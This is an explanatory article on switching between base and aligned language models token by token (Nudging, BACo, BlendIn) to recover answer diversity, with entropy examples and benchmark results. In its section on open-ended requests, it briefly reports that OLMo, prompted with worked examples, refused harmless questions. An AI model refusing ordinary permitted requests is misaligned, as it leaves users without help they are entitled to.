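# Switching between a base model and an aligned model token by token to recover output diversity

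## Base models, aligned models and the loss of diversity

Token-level switching generates text with two language models. At each step, both models read the text so far, and a rule decides which of them supplies the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The two models are usually closely related. One is a *base model*, which has been pretrained but has had no instruction or preference training. The other is an *aligned model*, which developers produce by training the base model further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Aligned models give better answers than their base models, but an aligned model's repeated answers to the same question tend to be very similar. Switching is meant to recover some of the base model's variety without retraining either model.

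### The next-token distribution

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, writes the conversion like this:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software samples from it by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore choose different tokens wherever more than one has a non-negligible probability, and after that each run continues from a different text.

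T is the temperature. At T = 1, the draw uses the model's own probabilities. A lower value shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a higher value spreads it out. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. For example, nucleus sampling with top-p = 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

In an invented example, only five tokens, A to E, have a nonzero probability at a given position in a text.

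| | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| Aligned model | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.25 |

The *top-1 probability* is the probability of the most likely token, which is 0.30 for the base model and 0.96 for the aligned one. *Entropy*, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. Its exponential is the effective number of choices, which would be 5 if the five tokens were equally likely and 1 if one were certain. When researchers call a model "uncertain" at some position, they mean only that its top-1 probability is low or its entropy is high.

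Both models rank A first, as base and aligned models do at most positions, so comparing only their top-ranked tokens would show no difference here. But ten draws from the base model give 4.3 different tokens on average, while ten from the aligned model give 1.4. About two times in three, all ten of the aligned model's draws are A. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 sharpens the contrast, because it keeps A to D for the base model but only A for the aligned model.

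Raising the temperature can recover some diversity. At T = 2, the aligned model's probability for A falls to 0.71. But the same temperature applies at every other position, including those where B to E would be mistakes.

### What alignment training does to the distribution

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, about six trillion tokens for the open model family Olmo 3. A model with only this training continues the text it is given. After a question, it may produce an answer, another question, or the rest of a forum thread, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text.

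Alignment then proceeds in stages, which *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes for two open model families. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of instructions and answers. Preference optimisation trains it on ranked answers, making the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. In these pipelines, reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a program verifies as correct. The finished model usually carries a suffix such as "Instruct" or "Chat".

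Mohammadi measured what this does to entropy in Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and its chat version. Each model continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" a hundred times for up to 64 tokens, and Mohammadi computed the entropy of the five most likely tokens at every step. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the aligned one, compared with 2.32 for five equally likely tokens. These averages correspond to roughly 2.8 and 1.9 effective choices. The test covered only one prompt and one rather old pair of models. The average gap is much smaller than in the invented example, though an average over 64 tokens can hide a few positions with a very large gap among many with none.

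### Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning

In this literature, diversity is a property of a group of answers to one prompt. A single answer cannot be diverse, however unusual its vocabulary, because the other answers in the group might be near copies of it. Evaluators, by contrast, score the quality of each answer separately and average the scores over the group.

Answers can vary in wording, which is called *lexical diversity*, or in meaning, which is called *semantic diversity*. "Visit Maine in July" and "July is a lovely month to see Maine" make the same suggestion in different words, while "Visit Maine in July" and "Visit Utah in July" differ by one word but recommend different states. Counting distinct words and phrases measures lexical diversity. To measure semantic diversity, researchers commonly use another model to convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning,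 then compute how far apart the vectors are.

Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 at successive stages of training, on 15 tasks. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished aligned versions, while lexical diversity held steady or rose. On story-writing prompts, one aligned version's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lexical rise may be an artefact of the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 rather than the 1.0 recommended for the base model, because base models tend to repeat phrases at low temperatures. The temperature is less likely to explain the fall in semantic diversity, since it should, if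 anything, have made the base model look less varied than it is.

A method may therefore restore varied phrasing without restoring any differences that matter to a reader. Mohammadi describes token variation as necessary but not sufficient for variation in meaning. However, the Maine and Utah sentences show that one uncertain token in the right place can change the whole recommendation, and that place can't be identified from a model's average entropy.

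### The size of the trade-off

The most direct illustration of this loss is a pilot experiment in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced a switching method called BACo. The researchers sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B and ten from its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The base model's ten answers contained 8.13 distinct meanings on average, with an average quality score of 1.28, compared with 2.58 distinct meanings and a score of 7.62 for the aligned model.

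The count of meanings follows a protocol from Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark for this problem. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as new. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To sort a group of answers, the program takes them one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing class. If the classifier finds no match, the answer starts a new class. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. A gap between eight and two and a half is well beyond what the classifier's errors would plausibly produce.

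The absolute level is less reliable than the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, an aligned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.24 distinct answers out of ten, on different prompts and without nucleus sampling. The quality score comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Wang and colleagues write that the aligned model has 5.95 times the quality of the base model, but this ratio means little because reward scores have no natural zero. It is safer to conclude that the aligned answers were far better.

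A high count of distinct meanings doesn't show that a model's answers are good, because an irrelevant answer also counts as distinct. Among the twenty aligned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the tiny Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten. But on a combined measure, which credits only new answers and weights them by quality, it scored 2.81, while GPT-4o scored 3.27 with only 2.88 distinct answers. Some of the base model's 8.13 meanings surely come from irrelevant answers too.

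Karouzos and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the loss comes from the disappearance of bad answers. On tasks with checkable results, they measured diversity across all outputs and then across only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct outputs. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost variety was among incorrect outputs. Nobody can make the same comparison for the WildChat prompts, because open-ended requests have no answer key.

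Like the pilot, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found less varied answers from the aligned model. It sampled ten answers per question from each of the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions. The answers formed an average of 9.26 clusters per question for the base model and 3.58 for the Instruct version. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the Instruct version. Because the clusters depend on shared word pairs, a paraphrase can count as a new answer, so the result is evidence about wording more than about meaning.

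Base models can lose diversity too. Fortier and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time and got comparisons ranging from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of the completions called time a river. Time was an extreme case, and for language the most common image reached only 21%. The effect still matters for switching, because a base model that takes over halfway through an answer reads text that the aligned model has partly written. Its situation may therefore be closer to the prompt with the added opening than to the original prompt.

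Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that alignment mostly reveals sameness that pretraining already created. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the base model on just under a thousand examples, only one of which compared time to a sandwich. The tuned model still compared time to a river, and the sandwich metaphor took hold only when they repeated its example five to seven times. The training experiments cover metaphors on five topics and one model, too little to settle where homogeneity comes from in general. If the argument holds more widely, it limits how much diversity any method can recover from a base model, because the base model must already have that diversity.

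### The handoff

BACo and its relatives start from the observation that the two models have opposite strengths, and that nobody has to choose one of them for a whole answer. Write c for the prompt plus everything generated so far, and y for the next token. The combined system samples from

P(y | c) = w · P_base(y | c) + (1 − w) · P_aligned(y | c), where w is either 0 or 1.

A *router*, which can be a fixed rule or a trained module, sets w for each new token. When w is 1 the base model writes the token, and when w is 0 the aligned model does, so every token is drawn from one model's unaltered distribution. A change from one model to the other during a single generation is a *handoff*. Averaging the two distributions, with w at about 0.5, would draw from a blend that matches neither model. In the running example, the blend gives A a probability of 0.63.

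The simplest routers compare the base model's top-1 probability with a *threshold*, γ. In the example, that probability is 0.30, so a router with γ set to 0.5 treats the position as uncertain. It is much less obvious what the router should do next, because a top-1 probability of 0.30 can arise in two different ways.

Suppose the user has asked for a summer trip in the United States, and the answer so far reads "You could spend a week in". Tokens A to E are now Maine, Utah, Alaska, Oregon and Hawaii. The base model is uncertain because several continuations are good. The aligned model loses this diversity by giving Maine a probability of 0.96.

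Just before the answer begins, A to E are five ways a web page might continue after such a request: the start of an answer, another question, a username, a date, or an advertisement. The base model is uncertain here because it lacks the habit of following instructions. The aligned model assigns 0.96 to starting an answer because its developers trained it to do so.

The probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no threshold on them can distinguish the cases. If the base model chooses the token, the suggested destinations vary again in the first case, but the second may produce an advertisement instead of an answer. If the aligned model chooses it, the second case gets an answer, but nearly every response in the first suggests Maine. Published methods have used each of these rules.

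## Finding where the two models disagree

Switching can only work if the two models differ on some tokens and agree on most of the others. Researchers find where they differ by running both models over the same text and comparing their next-token distributions at each position. This is usually called token distribution shift analysis, and later work most often borrows a version from 2023.

### Scoring the aligned model's answer

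Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the models in four steps:

1. The aligned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding, taking its most likely token at every position instead of drawing one at random.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and computes its own distribution for the next token.
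3. The researchers rank the base model's tokens by probability and look up where the aligned model's token falls in the ranking.
4. They label the position *unshifted* if that token ranks first, *marginal* if it ranks second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks any lower.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B and its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted, which would be about 23 shifted positions in a 300-token answer.

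Lin and colleagues also compared three pairs of models at this size. One of the aligned models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, and the other two only with supervised fine-tuning. The shifted share was 5 to 7% for all three pairs, slightly lower than the 7.8% above, so the type of training made little difference. However, these models are from 2023, and developers now do much more training after pretraining.

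The most common shifted tokens were stylistic. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open an answer politely, and "Here" and "1" begin a list. "However", "sorry" and "cannot" introduce a caution or a refusal, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads into a closing reminder. By contrast, in a sample answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were at unshifted positions. Refusals are probably overrepresented, because 200 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful or adversarial requests.

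A list of frequent tokens is weak evidence that most shifted positions are stylistic. "However" can recur in hundreds of answers, while a content word like "Chihuahua" may appear in only one, so content tokens could make up a large part of the shifted positions and still be too rare individually to reach the top of the list. Settling the question would require classifying every shifted position as style or content and counting each kind.

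The shifts were also concentrated near the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues tracked three quantities by position: the rank of the aligned model's token, the probability that the base model gave it, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions. The base model's probability for that token rose to nearly 1 by the end of the answer, while the divergence between the two models fell. Lin and colleagues concluded that a base model already contains the knowledge to answer and mostly needs a suitable opening. Given "Thank you for asking! The" as the start of a reply, the base model could continue fluently to the right answer.

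### Predicting disagreement from uncertainty

This analysis needs a finished answer from the aligned model, but a router has to decide while the answer is still being written. Routing would take less computation if the base model's distribution alone were enough to predict where the aligned model was likely to differ. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested this in *NUDGING*. They compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions, using 200 prompts from each of three sets: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), and the open-ended collection that Lin and colleagues had used. They kept the same definition of a shifted position.

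The two models disagreed more often as the base model's top-1 probability fell. For Llama-2-70B on the mathematics problems, their top tokens differed more than 90% of the time when that probability was below 0.1. Flagging positions where it was below 0.5 caught over 80% of the shifted positions but flagged only 11% of all positions.

The 90% figure is less striking than it sounds. If a model is well calibrated, tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.1 turn out to be the next token about 10% of the time. So when its top-1 probability is below 0.1, its top token should be wrong more than 90% of the time. Even a random draw from the base model's own distribution would differ from its top token that often. Fei and colleagues connect the result with calibration and attribute the uncertainty to the base model's lack of alignment training. But the same figure would appear if the base model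 had many acceptable continuations and the aligned model had settled on one of them.

The threshold result is more useful to a router, but it measures the share of shifted positions that the rule flags, not the share of flagged positions that are shifted. The second share depends on how common shifts are. If 5% of all positions are shifted, the lower of Lin and colleagues' figures, then the 80% of them that the rule catches make up 4% of all positions. The rule flags 11% of positions, so the other 7 percentage points are false alarms. If 7.8% are shifted, just under 5 points are false alarms. These base rates come from other models and prompts, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a large part of what the threshold flags is not shifted.

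At those false alarms, the base model is uncertain and the aligned model's token is among the base model's three most likely. At some of these positions, several continuations will be good, as when choosing a state for a summer trip. A router that sends every flagged token to the aligned model sends these too. The rule also misses up to a fifth of the shifted positions, because the base model is confident in a token that the aligned model would not choose. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the rule miss more shifted positions.

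Fei and colleagues also wanted to know whether a small aligned model could stand in for a large one at the shifted positions. They counted how often the large model's top token was among the small model's top three:

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

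They take this as a sign that small aligned models can replace large ones here. The claim is reasonable for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 on mathematics, but for OLMo, the large model's token was missing from the small model's top three more than half the time. Accepting any of the top three is also lenient, because a small model that decodes greedily writes only its first choice. However, a mismatch need not harm the answer, since two models can open it with different words that serve the same purpose, such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

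### Whether alignment is only style

The idea behind these measurements is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and found that its answers competed well with ChatGPT's. If the hypothesis is right, a switching method can let the base model write most of an answer without making it less accurate, and the aligned model only has to supply the style. If alignment also teaches abilities, the answer may get worse wherever the base model takes over the content.

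Lin and colleagues also supported the hypothesis with a prompting experiment. They gave base models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing a general instruction and three worked examples in the style of an assistant, and had OpenAI models score the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for its official aligned version. Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of its chat version. So a short prompt can replace much of what alignment does for ordinary questions. They add that training may still be necessary for coding and mathematics, and later criticism of the hypothesis has mostly focused on those areas.

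One way to test the hypothesis is to restrict which part of the network can change. A language model's internal layers turn the text into a vector h, and a final matrix W converts h into a score for each token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all the internal layers of a base model and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the final matrix, so that the distribution given by the new scores (W + ΔW)h matched the aligned model's as closely as possible. They call whatever this adjustment can learn "superficial knowledge", since it changes which tokens the model selects but not how it processes the text.

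For the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models, the adjustment recovered all of alignment's gains on tests of toxic and harmful output. It recovered an average of 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the gain on school mathematics. The 7B base model solved 3.7% of the mathematics problems, the adjusted model 14.0%, and the chat model 23.0%.

In one of these problems, a customer buys three kinds of pastry, and the correct total is $694. The base model ignored the quantities and added the prices per dozen. The adjusted model copied the aligned model's step-by-step layout and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The aligned model got $694. Given the aligned model's working up to that total, the base model favoured 8 as the first digit, where the aligned model wrote 6. That digit is a content token that determines whether the answer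 is correct.

Chen and colleagues also measured the divergence by position. The base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, where the adjustment brought the KL divergence close to zero. It worked less well later in the answer. A divergence near zero means that the whole distributions nearly match, so the adjusted model must have reproduced both the aligned model's word choices and the narrowness of its distribution in those first tokens. Adjusting the last layer is therefore enough to produce any loss of variety at the start of the answer, though Chen and colleagues did not measure diversity.

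Another test varies the amount of training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where a dataset was large enough. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multistep reasoning. If training taught only format, performance should have leveled off early.

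They then used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3 models' wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. So the hypothesis describes format fairly well but doesn't explain everything that post-training can do.

The same paper illustrates how style can mislead an evaluator. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. Preference scores like those behind Lin and colleagues' comparison can therefore overstate how much a prompt or a small amount of training has achieved.

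A model can also seem to lack an ability because of how it formats its answers. Fei and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to join the last letters of several words. It scored 2.7% because it wrote the letters in capitals, and 94% when the researchers ignored case.

Llama 3, however, was a clear exception to Fei and colleagues' results. Its developers had used the later stages of training to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the 8B aligned model scored 51.9%, compared with 41.4% for the 70B base model, even though the base model had worked examples in its prompt. Switching between the two models produced worse results on many tasks than using the small aligned model alone. On school mathematics, for instance, the combination scored 68.5% and the aligned model alone scored 73.3%. This drop, despite the base model being nearly nine times as large,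 would be hard to explain if alignment had added only style.

Disagreement can persist through a response when one of the models is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32B reasoning model write solutions and scored them with several 1.5B models from the same family. They counted any difference in the top token as a disagreement, which is stricter than Lin and colleagues' test for a shifted position. With a base model or an ordinary instruction-tuned model as the scorer, the disagreement rate fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose again to around 0.3 and stayed there. The rate between an instruction-tuned model and its base fell and remained low.

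The reasoning model is more than twenty times the size of the scorers, which alone would produce some disagreement. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5B reasoning model trained on similar data disagreed with the large one much less. The level of 0.3 is not far above the 22.3% of positions at which Lin and colleagues' Llama-2 pair disagreed by the same strict count. A more important difference is that the disagreement persists late into the response.

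Li and colleagues found that the mismatch rate dropped from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first several tokens of each sentence. The frequent mismatches were seemingly stylistic words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". But "wait" often begins a check of the previous reasoning step, so the choice of word can affect whether the model corrects a mistake. Stylistic and content tokens are harder to tell apart in reasoning models than in the polite openings of a chat model.

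Part of the dispute comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to replace "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use a model's weights θ

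The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks with a large C have a small C once a program can use a pretrained model. A program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so the definition puts earlier arguments based on all three on a common scale. Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so the researchers built working programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds.

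Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Starting from a pretrained model, reaching the best performance could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later stages of training, programs several orders of magnitude smaller reached the same level.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues, who had assumed that performance should level off quickly if the knowledge was already present. Under the new definition, a model can reach a good score with very little added information and still need much more to reach its best, so the two findings are compatible. The reply works, but the hypothesis it leaves is weaker than a switching method needs. When a router gives the base model a content token, the base model has to get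 it right from the text so far, with no program to adapt it. Even if the missing information would fit in a small program, its absence may be enough to change $694 to $894.

The hypothesis has held up reasonably well for open-ended requests, where diversity matters most, but not for mathematics or for heavily trained recent models. However, the dispute is about whether a base model can give good answers, and the measures used mostly score one answer at a time. Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, for example, a program that always gives the same excellent recipe scores as well as one that gives a different excellent recipe on each run. Alignment could therefore be entirely superficial in their sense and still remove most of the variety.

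### Why matching ranks can hide a loss of diversity

Alignment can reduce diversity even at the 77.7% of positions where the two models' top tokens match, because a rank identifies the token the aligned model chose but doesn't measure how much probability remains for the others. The five-token example counts as unshifted, although the effective number of choices has fallen from 4.7 to 1.25.

The label even depends on which token the aligned model happens to settle on. In the summer-trip version of the example, suppose that three different aligned models each put 0.96 on one state and 0.01 on each of the other four. The loss of choice is identical in all three:

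| Aligned model's favourite | Rank for the base model | Label | Effective choices | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 1 | Unshifted | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Utah | 2 | Marginal | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Oregon | 4 | Shifted | 1.25 | 1.66 |

KL divergence detects the change in every row, including the first. However, it combines the narrowing of the distribution with the move to a different favourite, so an average KL divergence can't show how much of each there was. Comparing the two models' entropies at the same position would measure the narrowing alone. Most positions can be unshifted even if entropy drops sharply at some of them, so ten answers could still nearly all recommend Maine.

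Rank counts also examine only the aligned model's own answer, a problem that would remain if researchers replaced ranks with entropies. Suppose this answer begins "You could spend a week in Maine" and describes lighthouses and lobster for another hundred tokens. Once "Maine" is in the text, the base model may well favour the same words, so most of those positions will count as unshifted. The analysis misses the answers about Utah or Alaska that the base model might have written, because no aligned answer leads there. The choice of Maine removes four destinations but counts as only one position out of a hundred or so, perhaps an unshifted one.

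Agreement late in an answer is therefore partly a result of the method. By then, the base model is continuing a long text whose style and subject come from the aligned model. Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment showed that even a short opening in that style can make a base model's output less varied.

A switching method produces text that neither model would have written alone, so the counts apply to it only approximately. When the base model supplies a word, the aligned model may disagree more often afterwards because the context is unfamiliar. To see what follows from such a replacement, researchers have to swap the token and let the generation continue, rather than score a finished answer. Some have done this with base and reinforcement-trained models.

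## Giving uncertain tokens to the aligned model

In Nudging, a large base model writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model supplies a word wherever the large one is uncertain. The base model then continues from the changed text. Fei and colleagues designed the method after finding that a low top-1 probability predicts disagreement between the two models. They wanted to avoid the compute needed to align large models. Developers normally align each size of a model separately, and for Tulu 3 405B, a large open model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 11,776 hours of GPU time.

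### The algorithm

Each round has five steps:

1. The base model drafts the next several tokens, and the program records its top-1 probability at each position.
2. The program finds the first position where that probability is below the threshold γ.
3. It keeps the draft before that position and discards the rest.
4. The aligned model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and supplies one word.
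5. The base model resumes from the extended text.

In the notation used earlier for a router, where w = 1 means that the base model writes, the rule is:

w = 1 if max P_base(y | c) ≥ γ, and w = 0 otherwise

The base model writes the whole answer when γ is 0, and the aligned model writes almost all of it when γ is 1. The rule does not depend on the aligned model's confidence, so that model's word goes into the answer even when it is a poor guess.

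Drafting several tokens at once doesn't affect the result. It reduces the number of calls to the base model when the model runs on a remote server, but it wastes tokens. Suppose that the aligned model writes a share R of the final answer and each draft is L tokens long. The share of the base model's tokens that the program discards is then at most

L / (1/R + L − 1)

For Llama-2 on open-ended prompts, R was 15.7% and L was 16, which gives a limit of 74.9%. The measured share was 73.3%. When both models run locally and keep their earlier computations in memory, the program can check one token at a time instead. This way, Llama-2-70B with a 7B aligned model ran at 87% of the speed of Llama-2-70B alone.

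### Two arithmetic problems

In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. The question is how many were not called back, and the answer is 39 + 4 − 26 = 17. The prompt asks for the reasoning steps, but Llama-2-70B on its own answers 21 without giving any.

In one example of Nudging, the base model's top-1 probability is below γ at the start, so the aligned model, Llama-2-13B-chat, writes "Sure,". The probability is still below γ for the next word, and the aligned model adds "I'd". The base model continues with "love to help you with that" and "I'm not sure I understand" before its top-1 probability drops below γ again. The aligned model then adds "So," and "let's", and the base model continues with "start with the", works through the problem and reaches 17.

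These four inserted words seem to work by changing the kind of text that the base model is continuing, since none of them contains a number or mentions basketball. A worked solution is a likely continuation of "So, let's start with the", and the base model gets the sum right when it writes out the steps, though it got the sum wrong when it answered directly.

In the other example, Doxa eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than her sister. Llama-2-70B alone adds 1 + 1 + 1, gets 3, and then starts repeating the question. With Llama-2-7B-chat inserting words, the answer opens with "Great", lists each person's slices in numbered steps, and ends with 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Fei and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate how the method can help, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it does.

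### Benchmark results

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 13 datasets with Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo, which date from 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the datasets are standard benchmarks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. The rest of the test consisted of open-ended and safety-critical requests. All models decoded greedily, with no worked examples in the prompt. The average scores on the eleven benchmarks, in percent, were:

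| Family (large model, small model) | Large base | Small aligned | Nudging | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In every model family, the combination did better on average than either model alone. On the last-letters test, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7%, the 2B aligned model 4.7%, and the two together 86.0%. This suggests that the base model already had the ability and only failed to apply it to the question. The base models' low scores therefore understate what they can do, and part of Nudging's gain over them comes from getting them to answer at all.

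Nudging's average lead over the large aligned models in the Llama-2 and OLMo families depends on one benchmark in each family. For Llama-2 it is Coin Flip, which asks which way up a coin ends after several people do or don't turn it over. The large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 38.3% on this benchmark and Nudging scored 57.4%. Without Coin Flip, the aligned model leads by 58.6% to 57.9%. For OLMo it is MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems on which Nudging scored 71.1% and the aligned model 32.8%. Without MultiArith, the aligned model leads by 39.8% to 37.8%. Nudging came close to the large aligned models in both families, but the evidence that it beat them is weak.

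Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with two methods that combine whole distributions at every token. One averages the distributions of the large base model and the small aligned model. The other, *proxy tuning*, takes the difference between a small aligned model and its own base, and applies that difference to the large base model's distribution. On 200 questions per benchmark, the averages were:

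| Method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |

Nudging leads by roughly 5 to 10 points. However, the averaging method used only each model's five most likely tokens, and proxy tuning only the top hundred, because commercial services return a limited number of probabilities. Both might have done better with full distributions. Nudging has the practical advantage of needing only the top-1 probability. It was also more than ten times faster than either method when all three ran through remote calls.

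Nudging's advantage over simpler methods mostly disappears on open-ended requests, where diversity matters most. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Nudging averaged 4.24 for Llama-2, 4.41 for Gemma-2 and 3.28 for OLMo. Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt with three worked examples, given to the base model alone, averaged 4.39, 4.45 and 3.25. On the benchmarks, however, Nudging scored well above the prompt. The gap was 24.6 points for OLMo, which refused harmless questions when given the prompt.

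### Tests on newer models

With Llama 3, adding the 70B base model to the 8B aligned model made many scores worse, which already casts doubt on how well Nudging generalizes. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging independently, with γ at 0.4. The base models included Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the aligned models were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

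On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, all six pairs they report in detail improved on the base model. The base models solved 11% and 32%, and the pairs solved between 27% and 67%. But the aligned versions of the same base models solved 87% and 86%, so even the best pair was 19 points behind. In Fei and colleagues' test, the gap on GSM8K was 2 points for Llama-2 and 11 for Gemma-2, and Nudging was ahead for OLMo. The aligned models were smaller than their partners by a similar factor in both studies, so the size ratio is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that training after pretraining now adds more mathematical ability, which a few inserted words can't supply.

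Nudging did less well on TruthfulQA, where a 1B Llama model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 58% to 51%, though 100 questions are too few to establish a difference of that size. Gan and colleagues' safety results are not usable, because one model pair scores 0.03 on a subset of the safety prompts and 0.52 on the full set, a gap far too large to be sampling error.

Gan and colleagues also found that pairs with more insertions tended to score worse, a correlation that was statistically significant on three of their six benchmarks. Their explanation is that a bad word from the aligned model makes the following text stranger, which makes the base model uncertain again and triggers another insertion. This is plausible, but the correlation rests on nine pairs of models, three of which use the same Qwen model for insertions. That model was a poor guide and made many insertions, so it could account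 for much of the pattern. Even in weak pairs, the insertions helped more than they hurt. When the researchers stopped all insertions after a limit of 15%, accuracy on GSM8K fell in each of the four pairs they tested, from 54% to 46% in one case.

Their proposed remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two distributions at uncertain positions instead of handing over the word. The aligned model's weight is

α = p_aligned / (p_base + p_aligned) + 0.1 · P_base(t)

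where the two p's are the models' top-1 probabilities and t is the aligned model's favourite token. On the full test sets, BlendIn's scores were within the margin of error of Nudging's. The formula also treats confidence as a sign of reliability, which is a questionable assumption where diversity is the goal. In the summer-trip example, where the base model gives Maine 0.30 and the aligned model gives it 0.96, α comes to 0.79 because the aligned model is so sure of Maine. That certainty is exactly what makes its answers repetitive.

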